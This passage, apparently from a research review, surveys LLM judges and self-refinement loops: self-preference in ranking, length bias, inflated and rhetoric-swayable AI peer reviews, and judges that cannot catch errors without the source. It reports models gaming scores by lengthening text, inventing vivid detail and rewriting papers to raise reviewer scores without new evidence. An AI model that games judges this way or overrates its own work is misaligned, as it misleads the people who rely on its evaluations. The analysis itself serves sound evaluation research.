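- Three human raters scored each essay. They came from a group of 23 native English speakers with a background in the humanities, and nobody rated two versions from the same series.

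With GPT-3.5, the inside judge and the human raters gave the original essays similar scores. The inside judge's scores then rose well above the human scores and stayed high, even when the human scores fell in the last round. The outside judge's scores stayed close to the human scores. Both judges were the same model with the same scoring guide, so the gap came from taking part in the revision, not from a general lack of skill at judging essays.

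The gap also depended on whether the author and the judge were given the same number of earlier rounds. Each was given either one or three. When the number was the same, the inside judge's scores diverged from the human scores, and more so with three rounds than with one. When the numbers differed, the gap was no longer statistically significant.

Pan and colleagues suggest that an author and judge with the same history come to misread the scoring guide in the same way, so the author makes changes that only this judge would reward. This would explain why giving just one of them more history reduced the problem. But with only 23 essays, a real gap could exist without being statistically significant, and it is unclear why a little more history would matter so much. It is safer to conclude that a judge that has followed the revisions is less trustworthy than a fresh copy of the same model that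 sees only the current version.

Of the four qualities scored separately, only grammar and punctuation kept improving according to both GPT-3.5 and the human raters. For depth, detail and style, the human scores levelled off after one round or fell in the last few rounds. Grammar has fairly fixed rules, so a judge is less likely to develop an odd standard for it.

The effect was weaker in GPT-4. Its scores were still higher than the human ones, especially in the middle rounds, but the human scores were rising by the end. Xu and colleagues found a similar advantage for larger models. Llama 2 70B's self-bias, its tendency to overrate its own output, stopped growing after about five rounds, while the self-bias of the 7B and 13B versions kept growing.

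Neither group of scorers could check whether the essays were true. The source for an essay about an applicant's childhood is the applicant's memory, and a model asked for more vivid detail may invent some. A revision could therefore have scored higher with both groups by adding a moving scene that never happened.

### A second look at Self-Refine

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *SELF-[IN]CORRECT*, repeated five of the seven Self-Refine tasks and looked at what the revisions changed. In the concept-writing task, the model often ignored its own feedback and just made the text longer. Longer texts scored better even when the model had not dealt with the concepts its feedback listed as missing. In the task of reversing a review's sentiment, each revision was just more positive than the last. In the code improvement task, the model gave variables ever longer and more descriptive names.

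Even when an automatic check shows that a text improved, the model may not have improved it for the reason it gave. Most of Self-Refine's gain on automatically checked tasks came from the concept-writing task.

Jiang and colleagues also had the models choose between each revision and the version before it. The models preferred the revision in 46.5% to 58.7% of cases, depending on the task, where 50% would mean no preference. On the acronym and dialogue tasks, the models' scores often fell after a revision.

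This seems to contradict the steady rise in scores that Xu and colleagues found. However, their translation loop discarded any revision that scored lower, so only the increases remained, whereas Self-Refine counts every revision. The tasks and models also differ, but the contrast fits the idea that a rising score can come from the selection rule as much as from how the model rates its work.

The main experiment in the same paper tests something that every self-scoring loop takes for granted, which is that a model can tell its better outputs from its worse ones. A model produced several answers to a question and then picked the best. Jiang and colleagues compared the picked answers with answers drawn at random from the same set:

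difference = average score of the picked answers − average score of the random answers.

In 54 of 56 tests, which covered 14 models and four kinds of task, a model's choice among its own answers was not significantly better than a random one. GPT-4 Turbo's accuracy on maths problems, for example, was 93.6% when its answers were chosen at random and 94.3% when it chose them itself. A model this accurate has little room to improve, and if its answers to a question are all right or all wrong, no choice can help. But weaker models with plenty of room did no better. Llama 2 70B's chat version did worse than chance, scoring 36.6% with its own choices and 42.5% with random ones.

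Stronger models tended to choose slightly better, which fits the findings on essays and translations. All of these studies used models from 2024 or earlier, so one could reasonably expect the problem to have faded since.

### Self-preference in models from 2026

A more recent test gives little support to that hope. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) used 620 medical questions that practising US doctors had asked. Eight models, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Qwen family, answered every question. Each model then ranked all eight answers from best to worst, without being told which model wrote which.

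A model that ranks its own answer first may simply have written the best answer. To allow for this, the researchers compared different judges' rankings of the same answer:

rank bias = average rank from the seven other judges − rank from the answer's own model.

A rank of 1 is best, so a positive number means the model ranked its own answer higher than the other judges did. The answer's quality cancels out because every judge ranks the same text.

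| Judge | Rank bias, in places | Difference in marks out of 5 | Competing answers ranked below its own |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +2.94 | +0.32 | 89.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | +2.22 | −0.75 | 93.7% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | +1.24 | +0.67 | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | +0.97 | +0.02 | 99.4% |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | +0.73 | +0.64 | 30.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +0.68 | +0.55 | 56.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | +0.65 | −0.09 | 59.8% |
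| Qwen 3.8 27B | +0.32 | 0.00 | 18.8% |

All eight models ranked their own answers higher than the other judges did, by an average of 1.22 places out of a possible 7. GPT-5.6 Sol ranked its own answers at about 1.7 on average, while the other judges ranked them at about 4.7. The Qwen models rarely ranked their own answers near the top, but still ranked them higher than any other judge did.

The usual precautions did little to reduce the judges' bias toward their own answers. The judges didn't know who had written each answer, and revealing the names slightly lowered the bias, from 1.24 places to 1.15 on a sample of 200 questions. Removing the scoring criteria left it at 1.26 on a sample of 100. So the models seem to respond to something in the text. Ansari and colleagues cite an earlier finding by Wataoka and colleagues that judges prefer text that is more predictable to them. A model writes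 by choosing probable words, so its own writing is almost by definition predictable to it.

In an editing loop, this would give the model's version an advantage over a human draft from the first rewrite, even if the content had not improved. Using a different model from the same company doesn't help much. Judges ranked the two answers from their own family 1.27 places higher than judges from other families did, though that figure includes each judge's ranking of its own answer. *Who Judges Matters* (2026), which studies judges that never score their own outputs, cites other work in which models favoured models that behave like them.

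Whether the effect has shrunk since 2024 depends on the measure. The closest measure to self-bias as Xu and colleagues defined it is the difference between a model's marks for its own answers and other judges' marks for them. By that measure, some of these models appear to show little or no bias toward their own answers. Claude Opus 5 gave its own answers almost the same marks as the other judges did, and GPT-5.6 Terra gave its own answers lower marks. But Terra gives low marks generally, and it still ranked its own answers above 93.7% of competing answers. A loop that chooses between an old version and a new one depends on the ranking, so low marks don't prevent self-bias from affecting the choice.

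Greater capability doesn't seem to remove the preference either. In three of the four families, the more capable model had the larger rank bias. The older studies found that stronger models were better at judging their own work, but those studies compared the models' judgments with human scores or correct answers. Ansari and colleagues compared models only with one another, and their check by doctors is still incomplete. If GPT-5.6 Sol recognises good medical advice that the others miss, some of its apparent bias is good judgment. A preference shared by all eight models would not show up in this comparison. There is good evidence that models still favour their own writing, but we can't tell from these results whether they overrate it by more or less than GPT-4 did.

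### A taste for length

The eight models do seem to share a preference for longer answers. When Ansari and colleagues compared answers to the same question, controlling for which model wrote each one and its position in the list, an answer twice as long ranked 1.31 places higher. Longer answers may deserve some of that advantage, because completeness was one of the criteria. But length does not explain self-preference, since the models favoured their own answers less when those answers were unusually long.

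In another experiment, Alvarez-Arenas and colleagues paired long medical answers with unrelated questions, and some model judges still gave the answers high scores. An answer to the wrong question cannot be complete, so these judges must have been rewarding how the text looked.

A model's marks can differ from an expert's even where the standards are formal. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam*, Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025) tested three models on the qualifying exam for the Polish body that settles disputes over public contracts. The models did well enough on the multiple-choice questions, but all failed the written part, in which candidates draft a legal judgment. Model judges often gave different marks from the official examiners. This is a case study of only three candidates, but the written judgment is the part of the exam where fluent text can most easily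 hide a wrong citation or a weak argument.

### AI reviewers at a scientific conference

Peer review is a larger test outside the laboratory. In *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated*, Emi (2025) ran his company's detector on the ICLR 2026 reviews and labelled 15,899 of them entirely AI-written. The more AI text a review contained, the higher the score it gave the paper.

The abstract of the paper by Abdulhai and colleagues says AI-written reviews scored papers a full point higher than human ones, but the results section gives averages of 4.43 and 4.13, a difference of 0.3. The smaller figure is the one to use because the paper reports the averages behind it. Each of the roughly 9,000 papers had one review of each kind, so differences in paper quality don't explain the gap. But the people who used AI to write their reviews may have been more lenient anyway, since a reviewer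 who hands the job to a model may not care much about the outcome.

Models that review papers on their own give much higher scores than people do. In *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026) had AI agents review 60 of the conference's papers. GPT-5.1's scores averaged 7.3 and Claude's 6.1, compared with 4.3 for human reviewers.

Generosity alone would not distort an editing loop, because adding three points to every version's score leaves their order unchanged. Generosity is also easy to change by prompting. *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?* (2026) compares five AI reviewers with human ones on 120 papers. All five scored the papers higher than people did under a standard prompt, by 0.4 to 2.9 points, but three scored them lower than people did under a strict one. The strict prompt lowered the scores of the most generous reviewer,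 a Gemini 3.5 model, by more than a point, yet its ranking of the papers came hardly any closer to the human reviewers' ranking. Telling a judge to be strict can lower its scores but may not make it any better at telling good work from bad.

That ability looks weak in the study by Baumann and colleagues. The AI reviewers' scores correlated at 0.49 with each other but only 0.15 with human scores. Among 8,015 papers with both human and AI-written reviews, an accepted paper had a higher human score than a rejected one about 82% of the time, and a higher AI score about 71% of the time. This comparison favours the human reviewers, because their scores helped decide which papers the conference accepted. Human reviewers also disagree a great deal with one another, so a low correlation with them does not prove bad judgment.

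The same researchers then effectively ran one round of an editing loop. They gave a model a paper's full text and an AI review of it, had the model rewrite the paper, and sent the new version back to the AI reviewers. The scores rose by an average of 0.45 points, although nobody had run a new experiment or checked the result.

In Emi's data, papers with more AI text received lower scores, which seems to conflict with Baumann and colleagues' result. Plagiarism Today's *AI Conference Overrun with AI Peer Review* (2025) puts the gap between fully human and fully AI-written papers at about a point. But those are different papers, and people who let a model write the whole paper may also have done weaker research. Baumann and colleagues compared two versions of the same paper, so the research stayed the same. Some of the 0.45 points may be a fair reward for a clearer explanation, but the AI reviewers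 could not distinguish a clearer explanation from a claim that had become stronger in the rewriting unless they compared the new version with the old one or with the data.

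## What a reviewer can detect without the source

Some errors leave no trace in a text, so a reviewer can't find them by reading it more carefully. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) gives an example from a system that answers questions from passages it looks up. When asked the average cost of adding a second storey to a house, the system replied that its three passages did not contain enough information to say. A model acting as judge found nothing wrong with this reply in three separate runs. When the same judge was also given the passages, it identified a range of $100 to $300 per square foot in one of them.

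### The information limit

Suppose the system would give the same reply to two sets of passages, one with a price range and one without. The reply is faithful to the set without the price range but unfaithful to the set with it. A reviewer who sees only the reply reads the same words in both cases and has no basis for giving different verdicts, so any verdict they give will be wrong in one of the cases.

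Information theory has a general form of this limit, called the data-processing inequality. Let *W* be the source, *Y* the text and *R* the review. If the reviewer learns about the source only through the text, then

*I*(*W*; *R*) ≤ *I*(*W*; *Y*),

where *I*, the mutual information, measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. In plain words, a review based only on a text can't reveal more about the source than the text does. A better model, or more time to think, may get more out of the clues in the text but can't add new ones. Background knowledge tells a reviewer which sources are likely, but not which one the writer had.

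A reviewer without the source is most limited when correct and incorrect texts look equally plausible. If one of ten such texts is wrong, a reviewer who approves all ten misses the error, one who rejects all ten also rejects nine correct texts, and one who picks a text at random finds the error one time in ten. Balanced accuracy, the average of the share of wrong texts flagged and the share of correct texts passed, is 0.5 for all three reviewers, which is no better than chance.

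### What the text alone can reveal

Real texts often contain clues that a blind reviewer can notice, such as a table and a paragraph that give different totals, percentages that add up to 130, or a claim that clashes with common knowledge. *Artificial intelligence to enhance research integrity in evidence-based medicine* describes another check, the GRIM test, which determines whether a reported average is possible given the number of people. If 20 people each give a whole-number rating, their average must be a multiple of 0.05, so an average of 3.47 is impossible.

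But an error can easily be consistent with everything around it. The false figure of 14 mmHg in the blood-pressure note would pass the GRIM test, as any whole number would. Even invented patient data can be statistically plausible. Editors of the journal *Anaesthesia* found false data in 44% of 153 trials when they examined the individual patient data, which someone who reads only the manuscript doesn't have.

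Kumar and colleagues gave a blind judge an extra tool that looked for contradictions between an answer's statements. False alarms fell from 12.4 to 4.3 per error-free answer, but the share of real errors found also fell, from 65% to 30%. Most of the errors contradicted the source but nothing else in the answer.

Common knowledge can mislead a judge too. In another test, a judge with no source flagged 20% of correct answers when it saw only the answer and 54% when it also saw the question. The question contained no evidence about the answer, but the judge probably answered it from common knowledge and rejected any answer that differed. The two prompts also differed in wording, so this explanation is uncertain.

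A finished text also doesn't show how much checking went into it. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) argues that a judge that reads only the final text of a research proposal can't tell whether anyone checked its claims against the literature, so it may reward one proposal for hiding earlier work and penalise another for citing it.

Even when the text contains enough evidence, models often miss the error. *FLAWS* (Xi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) used two models to create 713 test cases, each a machine-learning conference paper with one inserted error. Each error undermined one of the paper's main claims, and the instructions required it to be detectable from the text alone. Five models then listed up to ten suspicious passages per case, most serious first. GPT 5 did best, but its lists included the error in only 39.1% of cases. The first passage listed contained the error in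 5 to 9% of cases, depending on the model.

These rates are low partly because the researchers discarded any error that the model could find again after inserting it. Newer models may also do better. Still, people checked 118 of the insertions and judged 110 to be genuine scientific errors. Anyone with the original paper could have located the altered passages in seconds with an ordinary file comparison, but would still have had to decide which version was right.

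### Four levels of access

A reviewer may have only the text, or also the previous draft, a reference answer or the source. A reference answer is another text already accepted as correct, such as a professional translation or an expert's summary. The table applies the four levels to the final version of the blood-pressure note: "In a 40-patient pilot, the drug lowered blood pressure by 14 mmHg."

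| The reviewer has the text and | 14 instead of 4 | "may" gone | Dropouts gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing else | Only if 14 seems too large | No | No |
| the previous draft | Only if 14 seems too large | No, the previous draft had already lost it | Yes |
| a reference answer | Yes, if it gives the figure | Yes, if it kept the caveat | Yes, if it mentions them |
| the source | Yes | Yes | Yes |

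Unlike the previous draft, a reference answer can reveal errors introduced before the latest round of editing, but its author also had to choose what to include and how to word it. If the reference leaves out the dropouts, the reviewer has no reason to notice that the draft omits them too. The reviewer can answer all three questions only by carefully comparing the draft with the source.

### How small approved changes add up

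Reviewing each version against the one before it can seem safe because every change is small. Let *d*(*a*, *b*) be the difference in meaning between two versions, and suppose that the reviewer rejects any revision that differs from the previous draft by more than *e*. If *x*₀ is the first draft and *xₙ* the version after *n* rounds, then

*d*(*x*₀, *xₙ*) ≤ *d*(*x*₀, *x*₁) + *d*(*x*₁, *x*₂) + … + *d*(*xₙ*₋₁, *xₙ*) ≤ *n* × *e*.

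The first step assumes that the direct difference between two versions is never larger than the sum of the differences along the way, as with distances on a map. The reviewer can therefore approve a total change of up to *n* × *e* without breaking the rule. Any errors in the first draft add to the drift from the source.

For example, a source might report that a chemical "may be associated with" a disease. The first revision changes this to "is associated with", the second to "contributes to" and the third to "causes". If each change counts as one step, a reviewer who compares each revision only with the previous version and allows one step per round will pass all three. A reviewer who applied the same limit to the difference from the source would reject the second revision. That rule keeps the text within one step of the source, however many rounds there are.

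The total change reaches its maximum, *n* × *e*, only when every change goes in the same direction. Changes in unrelated directions partly cancel, and their typical total grows with the square root of *n*, so nine rounds would produce a change of about 3*e* instead of 9*e*. AI edits probably fall between these two cases. Belem et al. and Abdulhai et al. measured changes that mostly leaned in one direction, but Laban et al. measured losses that slowed down over repeated edits.

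Lowering *e* may not reduce the total drift, because a strict reviewer who approves twenty small changes can let through as much drift as a lenient one who approves ten changes twice the size.

### Three judges with and without the source

Kumar and colleagues measured how much access to the source helps a judge by using the same judge and prompt and changing only what the judge saw. The judges were Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, and the ranges in the table cover all three. Each judge assessed 1,100 claims from 11 collections, which people had labelled as supported or unsupported by a document, and 300 answers based on retrieved passages, 250 of which contained errors that people had marked.

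| Measure | Without the source | With the source |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy on claims | 0.565–0.587 | 0.775–0.795 |
| F1 score for locating errors in answers | 0.185–0.217 | 0.336–0.476 |
| Share of the text flagged in error-free answers | 73–80% | 25–57% |

The F1 score is high only when a judge both finds most of the errors and flags little else. The worst judge with the source beat the best judge without it on both scores. Claude Opus 4.8 costs 10 to 17 times as much as Gemini 2.5 Flash, yet without the source the three judges' balanced accuracies differed by no more than 0.022. This result is consistent with the information limit but doesn't prove that the judges had reached it. The researchers didn't measure how much information the texts contained, and a different model might make better use of the clues.

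The table also shows that these blind judges flagged most of the text even in answers with no errors, so they were not simply too trusting. On a set of news summaries, Gemini 2.5 Flash without the article flagged 93% of the sentences with errors, but also 80% of the correct ones. With the article, it flagged only 31% of the correct sentences and found slightly fewer of the errors. The source therefore helped there mainly by reducing the number of correct sentences the model flagged.

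How much the source seems to help also depends on the scoring method. In a larger test on 400 answers, a small model decided whether each complaint matched an error that people had marked. By this method, the judge found 91% of the errors with the source and 65% without it. By a stricter method based on overlap with quoted text, it found 92% with the source and 95% without it. The 95% is probably too high, because a judge without the source that quotes most of an answer gets credit under the stricter method for errors it never identified. The scores in the table are more trustworthy because they don't depend on either method.

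The source didn't always help much. Balanced accuracy rose only from 0.614 to 0.639 on dialogues and from 0.689 to 0.700 on summaries of long documents. For two sets of translations out of English, having the source lowered the share of errors the judge found by 7 to 11 percentage points. The researchers suggest that the source drew the judge's attention towards meaning in a language it reads less well.

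The three researchers, who work at the company Hosho, recorded 83 predictions before running the experiments, but in a private repository that outsiders could not check when the paper appeared. Of the 81 predictions they tested, 32 met the standard they had set and 50 went in the predicted direction. Most of the quantitative predictions failed, including several about individual items that were based on measures of information. The contrast between blind and informed judges is much better supported. The researchers also found that acting on a blind judge's reports can make a text worse.

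### Wrong documents and reference answers

A source document helps a judge only if it is the right one. In a test by Kumar and colleagues, a judge with no document averaged 12.4 false alarms per error-free answer. The correct source reduced this to 7.5, while a source from a different question increased it to 20.9. The judge with the wrong document also found more of the real errors than it did with no document (76% compared with 61%), but mainly because it flagged more of everything.

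More surprisingly, a correct reference answer also did harm. The researchers gave Gemini 2.5 Flash sentences from the news summaries, either alone or with the article, a human-written summary, or both.

| The judge had the sentence and | Balanced accuracy | Correct sentences flagged |
|---|---|---|
| nothing else | 0.565 | 80% |
| the human summary | 0.552 | 85% |
| the article | 0.769 | 31% |
| the article and the human summary | 0.618 | 70% |

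Giving the judge a correct summary alongside the article undid most of the benefit of having the article. Two faithful summaries of an article can include different facts, so a true sentence in the one being judged may have no counterpart in the other. The judge seems to have treated such sentences as errors even though it could have found support for them in the article. This may be because comparing two short summaries is easier than searching a long article, but the experiment did not test that explanation. Two further runs gave almost the same results, but all the runs used the same judge and the same set of articles.

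The reference answer helped when each question had a single correct answer. Balanced accuracy was 0.919 with the reference answer, 0.852 with the background material and 0.645 with neither. Some of the reference answer's advantage is automatic, because a correct answer will largely repeat it. Editing prose is usually more like summarising than answering such questions, so it is risky to show a reviewer an approved earlier version alongside the source.

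Automatic measures of translation quality can also rely too heavily on a reference translation. Gain and colleagues argue that fidelity must be judged against the source, since a reference is only one possible translation and may contain mistakes. They tested three measures that use the source, the translation and a reference together. They kept a good translation unchanged and replaced either the source or the reference with an unrelated sentence. With the widely used measure COMET, a wrong source lowered the average score from 0.88 to 0.84, while a wrong reference lowered it to 0.45. COMET would therefore give a high score to a translation of a different sentence, as long as it matched the reference.

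The other two measures responded much more to the source. A wrong reference damaged XCOMET-XXL's scores 1.5 times as much as a wrong source did, and MetricX-24's 1.3 times as much. For translations out of English, MetricX-24 responded about equally to both. An unrelated sentence is an extreme substitute, so the test may not show how these measures handle small disagreements between source and reference.

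However, Gain and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Huang and colleagues in which references consistently improved the scores that language models gave to translations, while the source sometimes didn't help. A good reference may help more than the source when a model is weak in the source language. But a translation can agree with its reference and still be unfaithful to the source, because both can contain the same mistake.

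### How much of the source a judge needs

A judge may need only a small part of the source to find most errors. Kumar and colleagues gave a judge only the three source sentences closest to each claim, which together made up 11% of the source. The judge found 90.8% of the marked errors, compared with 92.7% with the full source. But false alarms rose from 3.36 to 3.73 per error-free answer, so the result missed the standard the researchers had set in advance. When they removed the closest sentences and kept the rest of the source, false alarms nearly tripled.

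This works well enough for checking claims in the text, but poorly for finding omissions. Someone has to choose the sentences by their similarity to the text, which no longer contains a claim that would match a deleted fact. In the final blood-pressure note, searching for support for the 14 mmHg figure might never turn up the sentence about the two dropouts.

Placing the source among as many as ten irrelevant documents reduced the share of errors the judge found by only 2 to 5 percentage points. Asking the judge to restate the source before reviewing a summary made it less accurate, even though most of the restatements were faithful. Requiring it to cite a numbered source sentence for each complaint cut false alarms from 3.36 to 2.88 and barely reduced detection.

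An incomplete source can be more dangerous than a short one if the judge treats an omission as evidence. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (Shah, Kakade and Patel, 2026) studied this with internet technical standards, which newer standards often replace. Each judge received an answer that cited an outdated standard, along with the titles, dates and abstracts of the old and new standards. In some conditions, it also received a line from a record of which standards were still in force. With a correct record, every judge caught at least 47 of 48 outdated citations. The researchers then deleted half the replacements from the record, so it wrongly listed 24 outdated standards as current. The table shows how many of those 24 errors each judge caught.

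| Judge | No record | Incomplete record | Incomplete record with a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 | 23 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 | 17 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 | 5 |

The judges had the same evidence in the abstracts each time, but when the record was incomplete, they mostly passed the answers without comment. Changing the line from "in force" to "no replacement recorded", which was true, barely helped. Gemini then caught 6 of the 24, and Gemma still caught none.

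With a warning that the record might omit replacements, three of the four judges caught most of the errors the record had caused them to miss. But false alarms also returned. GPT-5.5 wrongly flagged 8 of 48 standards that had newer updates but were still in force, the same number as with no record, compared with none when it had the record without the warning. The warning seems to have made the judges ignore the record rather than weigh it more carefully. The test covers only one kind of error and 24 cases, although the drop in errors caught recurred when Shah and colleagues deleted a different random half of the record.

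In an editing loop, a reviewer might receive only an extract from the research notes and assume that anything it doesn't contradict is fine. Telling the reviewer that the extract is incomplete would be a sensible precaution, but the reviewer still couldn't check the text against the missing pages.

### Human raters with and without the source

People face the same limit. *Toward Machine Translation Literacy* (2025), a study of how ordinary users perceive imperfect translations, includes a Spanish sentence about several small screens that was translated into English as "There were several girls in glasses." The English is fluent and describes something ordinary, so someone who can't read the Spanish has little reason to doubt it.

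*Context-Aware Monolingual Human Evaluation of Machine Translation* (Picinini and Castilho, 2025) provides the most favourable evidence for review without the source. Four professional translators rated machine translations from English into Brazilian Portuguese and marked their errors, first without the English and then, a week later, with it. They could read the whole translated document each time. When they assessed a single system, their average ratings were nearly identical, at 3.7 and 3.8 out of 5. When they compared two systems, they preferred the same one with and without the source. The researchers concluded that 325 of the 333 errors, or 98%, were detectable from the Portuguese alone.

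Context explains much of this success. One translation used three different Portuguese words for the Great Wall of China, including the word for the wall of a room. Another called Notre Dame "he", although the Portuguese word for cathedral is feminine. A reviewer needed the source to detect eight other errors, six of which were major. In one, a mountain ridge that was "steep" in English became "incredible". In another, a sentence telling customers that they need an account to bid in an auction disappeared.

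The 98% figure reflects these translations more than blind review in general. The texts totaled only about 2,000 words, and clumsy machine translation leaves clues that polished prose does not. The translators also knew English, so when a "guest" on a shopping website became the Portuguese word for a hotel guest, they could guess which English word had caused the mistake. A particular reviewer may also miss errors that are detectable. Without the source, one translator marked 6 errors in a set of sentences in which another marked 46. With the source, the first translator marked 17.

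In *Relations between comprehensibility and adequacy errors in machine translation output*, Popović (2020) found that 30% of the major errors of meaning in the translations she analysed were in text that readers found fully comprehensible. A reader who relied on confusion to spot errors would have missed these. This is less reassuring than the result above, but the two can both be right, since a comprehensible sentence may still clash with the rest of the document.

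Having the source doesn't guarantee that people will use it. In *Revisiting the Gold Standard*, Liu, Fabbri and colleagues (2022) asked raters to score summaries that 12 systems had written of 100 news articles. In one condition, raters scored how much they liked each summary without having the article. In another, they had the article and scored how well the summary covered the article's important content. The systems' average scores in the two conditions correlated at 0.926, and raters strongly favoured longer summaries in both.

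When four raters scored summaries with the article available, their scores had a correlation of 0.40 with their own scores without it, but only 0.19 with other raters' scores with it. A rater's personal taste therefore predicted their informed score better than other raters' informed judgments of the same summary did. The summaries that people liked may also have covered the articles better, but this result makes that less convincing as a full explanation. The raters were judging coverage, and raters asked to check individual facts might have relied more on the article.

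A rating form can at least require raters to answer a question about the source. In *SEAHORSE* (2023), a collection of human ratings of summaries, raters judge comprehensibility, repetition and grammar from the summary alone, and separately answer whether the article supports all the information in the summary.

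## When acting on review comments repairs a text and when it damages it

Blind judges often flag most of a text even when it contains no errors, so a model that acts on their reports will rewrite a lot of correct material. The revision improves the text only if it removes more errors than it adds.

### Counting repairs and damage

Suppose that a share *c* of the items in a text are correct, where an item could be a claim, a number or an answer. A revision corrects a share *f* of the wrong items, the fix rate, and spoils a share *b* of the correct ones, the break rate. The share of correct items then changes by

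(1 − *c*)*f* − *cb*.

The revision does more harm than good if *b* is greater than *f*(1 − *c*)/*c*. The table shows this limit for a reviser that corrects half of all errors.

| Correct before revision | Highest break rate without a net loss |
|---|---|
| 50% | 50% |
| 80% | 12.5% |
| 90% | 5.6% |
| 95% | 2.6% |
| 99% | 0.5% |

A reviser careful enough to improve a poor draft can still damage a good one. If every round corrected the same fraction *f* of the wrong items and introduced errors into the same fraction *b* of the correct ones, the share of correct items would approach *f*/(*f* + *b*), and a text that started above that level would get worse.

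Rewriting prose can easily exceed these limits. Annotators in the study by Wu and colleagues judged that rewriting had changed the meaning of about 18% of scientific claims. If 95% of a paper's claims were initially correct, and every change in meaning made a correct claim wrong, a rewrite with that rate of change would add more errors than it removed, even if it corrected every original error.

Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, applied the same accounting to 29 models that answered questions and then reconsidered their answers without new information. Llama 3.1 8B, tested on arithmetic problems, corrected 35% of its wrong answers and broke 19.1% of its correct ones. The larger Llama 3.1 70B, tested on yes-or-no questions about a passage, also corrected 35% of its wrong answers but broke only 5.4% of its correct ones. Yet the 8B model's accuracy rose by 25.5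 percentage points and the 70B model's fell by 1.1, because the 8B model started with 17% of its answers right and the 70B model with 89%.

The 25.5-point gain calls for some caution because Zhang's set-up probably lowered the accuracy of the model's first answers. In another study, the same 8B model solved 88% of a sample of problems from the same collection. Some of the repairs may also have come from redoing the calculation, without the model noticing a mistake.

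A score can stay nearly the same because repairs and damage offset each other or because neither occurred. When Phi-4-reasoning-plus reconsidered 1,319 arithmetic answers, it corrected 27 wrong answers but made 31 correct ones wrong, so its number of correct answers went from 1,220 to 1,216. OLMo-3-7B had a rule to keep each answer unless it found a definite reason to change it. Its score stayed at 533 because it made no correct answers wrong and corrected none of its 786 wrong ones.

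Across all the models, reconsidering their answers lowered accuracy in 20 of 28 tests on the yes-or-no questions, 10 of 28 on arithmetic and 9 of 26 on cause and effect. Zhang also tried five wordings of the request on the yes-or-no questions with 11 models, and all five lowered average accuracy. A neutral request to double-check did the least damage, while pressing the models to change their answers added more new errors than corrections.

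### A request to revise with no comments

Kumar and colleagues also had models act on the reports of their blind and informed judges. One test used 300 arithmetic word problems, of which Llama 3.1 8B had solved 265. When the model was told to revise its solutions but given no comments, it broke 69 of the 265 correct ones. Its accuracy fell by 19.3 points, or 58 problems, so it must have repaired 11 of the 35 wrong ones.

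The model repaired 11 of the 35 wrong solutions (31%) and broke 26% of the correct ones. With 11 repairs, breaking more than 11 correct solutions, or about 4% of them, was enough to make the revision a net loss. Even if the model had repaired all 35 errors, it would have finished with 34 fewer correct solutions than before. At these rates, repeated rounds would lower the share of correct solutions towards 55%.

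Kumar and colleagues suggest that the model has nothing further to consult once it has finished a calculation, so an unexplained request to revise encourages it to change a correct answer. The first claim is not fully convincing, because one can redo a calculation. The second is more plausible, since people rarely ask for a revision of something they think is right.

### Feedback from a judge that cannot see the requirements

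In a larger test, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 14B wrote 1,080 responses to instructions containing 1,664 constraints, such as length, format and required keywords. The responses satisfied 84% of the constraints. Gemini 2.5 Flash then reviewed the responses, the original models revised them once with access to the original instructions, and a program checked every constraint again. In one condition in the table, the program supplied an accurate list of the failed constraints. The repair counts in the last two rows are estimates from the net changes.

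| Feedback to the model | Constraints fixed | Constraints broken | Satisfied afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind judge's report | 90 | 331 | 70% |
| None, only a request to revise | 98 | 56 | 87% |
| Informed judge's report | about 128 | 64 | 88% |
| Program's list of failed constraints | about 111 | 13 | 90% |

Compared with no report, the blind judge's reports hardly changed the number of repairs but raised the share of satisfied constraints that the models broke from about 4% to about 24%. The informed judge's reports did only slightly better than no report, and on a smaller sample they did slightly worse after one round.

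Of the 331 broken constraints, the judge had wrongly reported 185 as faults. It had not mentioned the other 146, which the models broke while revising something else. A more accurate judge would not directly prevent this second kind of damage.

This blind judge saw only the response and not the task, so a response entirely in capitals would look like a mistake to it even if the user had asked for capitals. In practice, a judge usually sees the user's request but may lack a style guide, a policy or a source document. Kumar and colleagues tested a closer case on 300 of the responses by showing the judge the request with the constraints removed. Acting on its reports broke 66 constraints and fixed 28, which lowered the share satisfied by 8.0 points. A bare request to revise raised that share by 5.9 points on the same responses. Two repeats gave almost the same loss, so the damage does not depend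 on hiding the whole task.

More rounds of feedback from the judge that saw only the response made the damage worse. On the same 300 responses, the share of constraints satisfied fell from 85.1% to 73.1% after one round, 70.6% after two and 68.3% after three. Most of the loss came in the first round, so stopping early would have prevented little of it. With an informed judge, the share rose to 92.6% by the third round, and with bare requests to revise it reached 89.9%.

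Acting on only the blind judge's most serious complaint reduced the loss from 10.1 points to 3.8. Showing the judge the constraints helped more. With a random selection of about 63% of them, the loop gained 4.2 points, nearly as much as the 4.8 it gained with all of them.

### Three tasks and two judges

In the same experiment on question answering, the blind judge saw both the question and the answer and lacked only the background material, so the objection about the hidden task does not apply. The table shows the change in percentage points after one round on samples of 300 per task. Kumar and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge and repeated the tests with Claude Haiku 4.5.

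| Feedback | Following instructions | Question answering | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, only a request to revise | +5.9 | −3.0 | −19.3 |
| Gemini, blind | −12.0 | −3.7 | −3.7 |
| Claude Haiku, blind | −9.2 | −7.3 | −3.7 |
| Gemini, informed | +4.8 | +1.3 | −2.0 |
| Claude Haiku, informed | +7.1 | +15.7 | +5.7 |
| Automatic check against the correct result | +7.4 | +4.7 | +3.0 |

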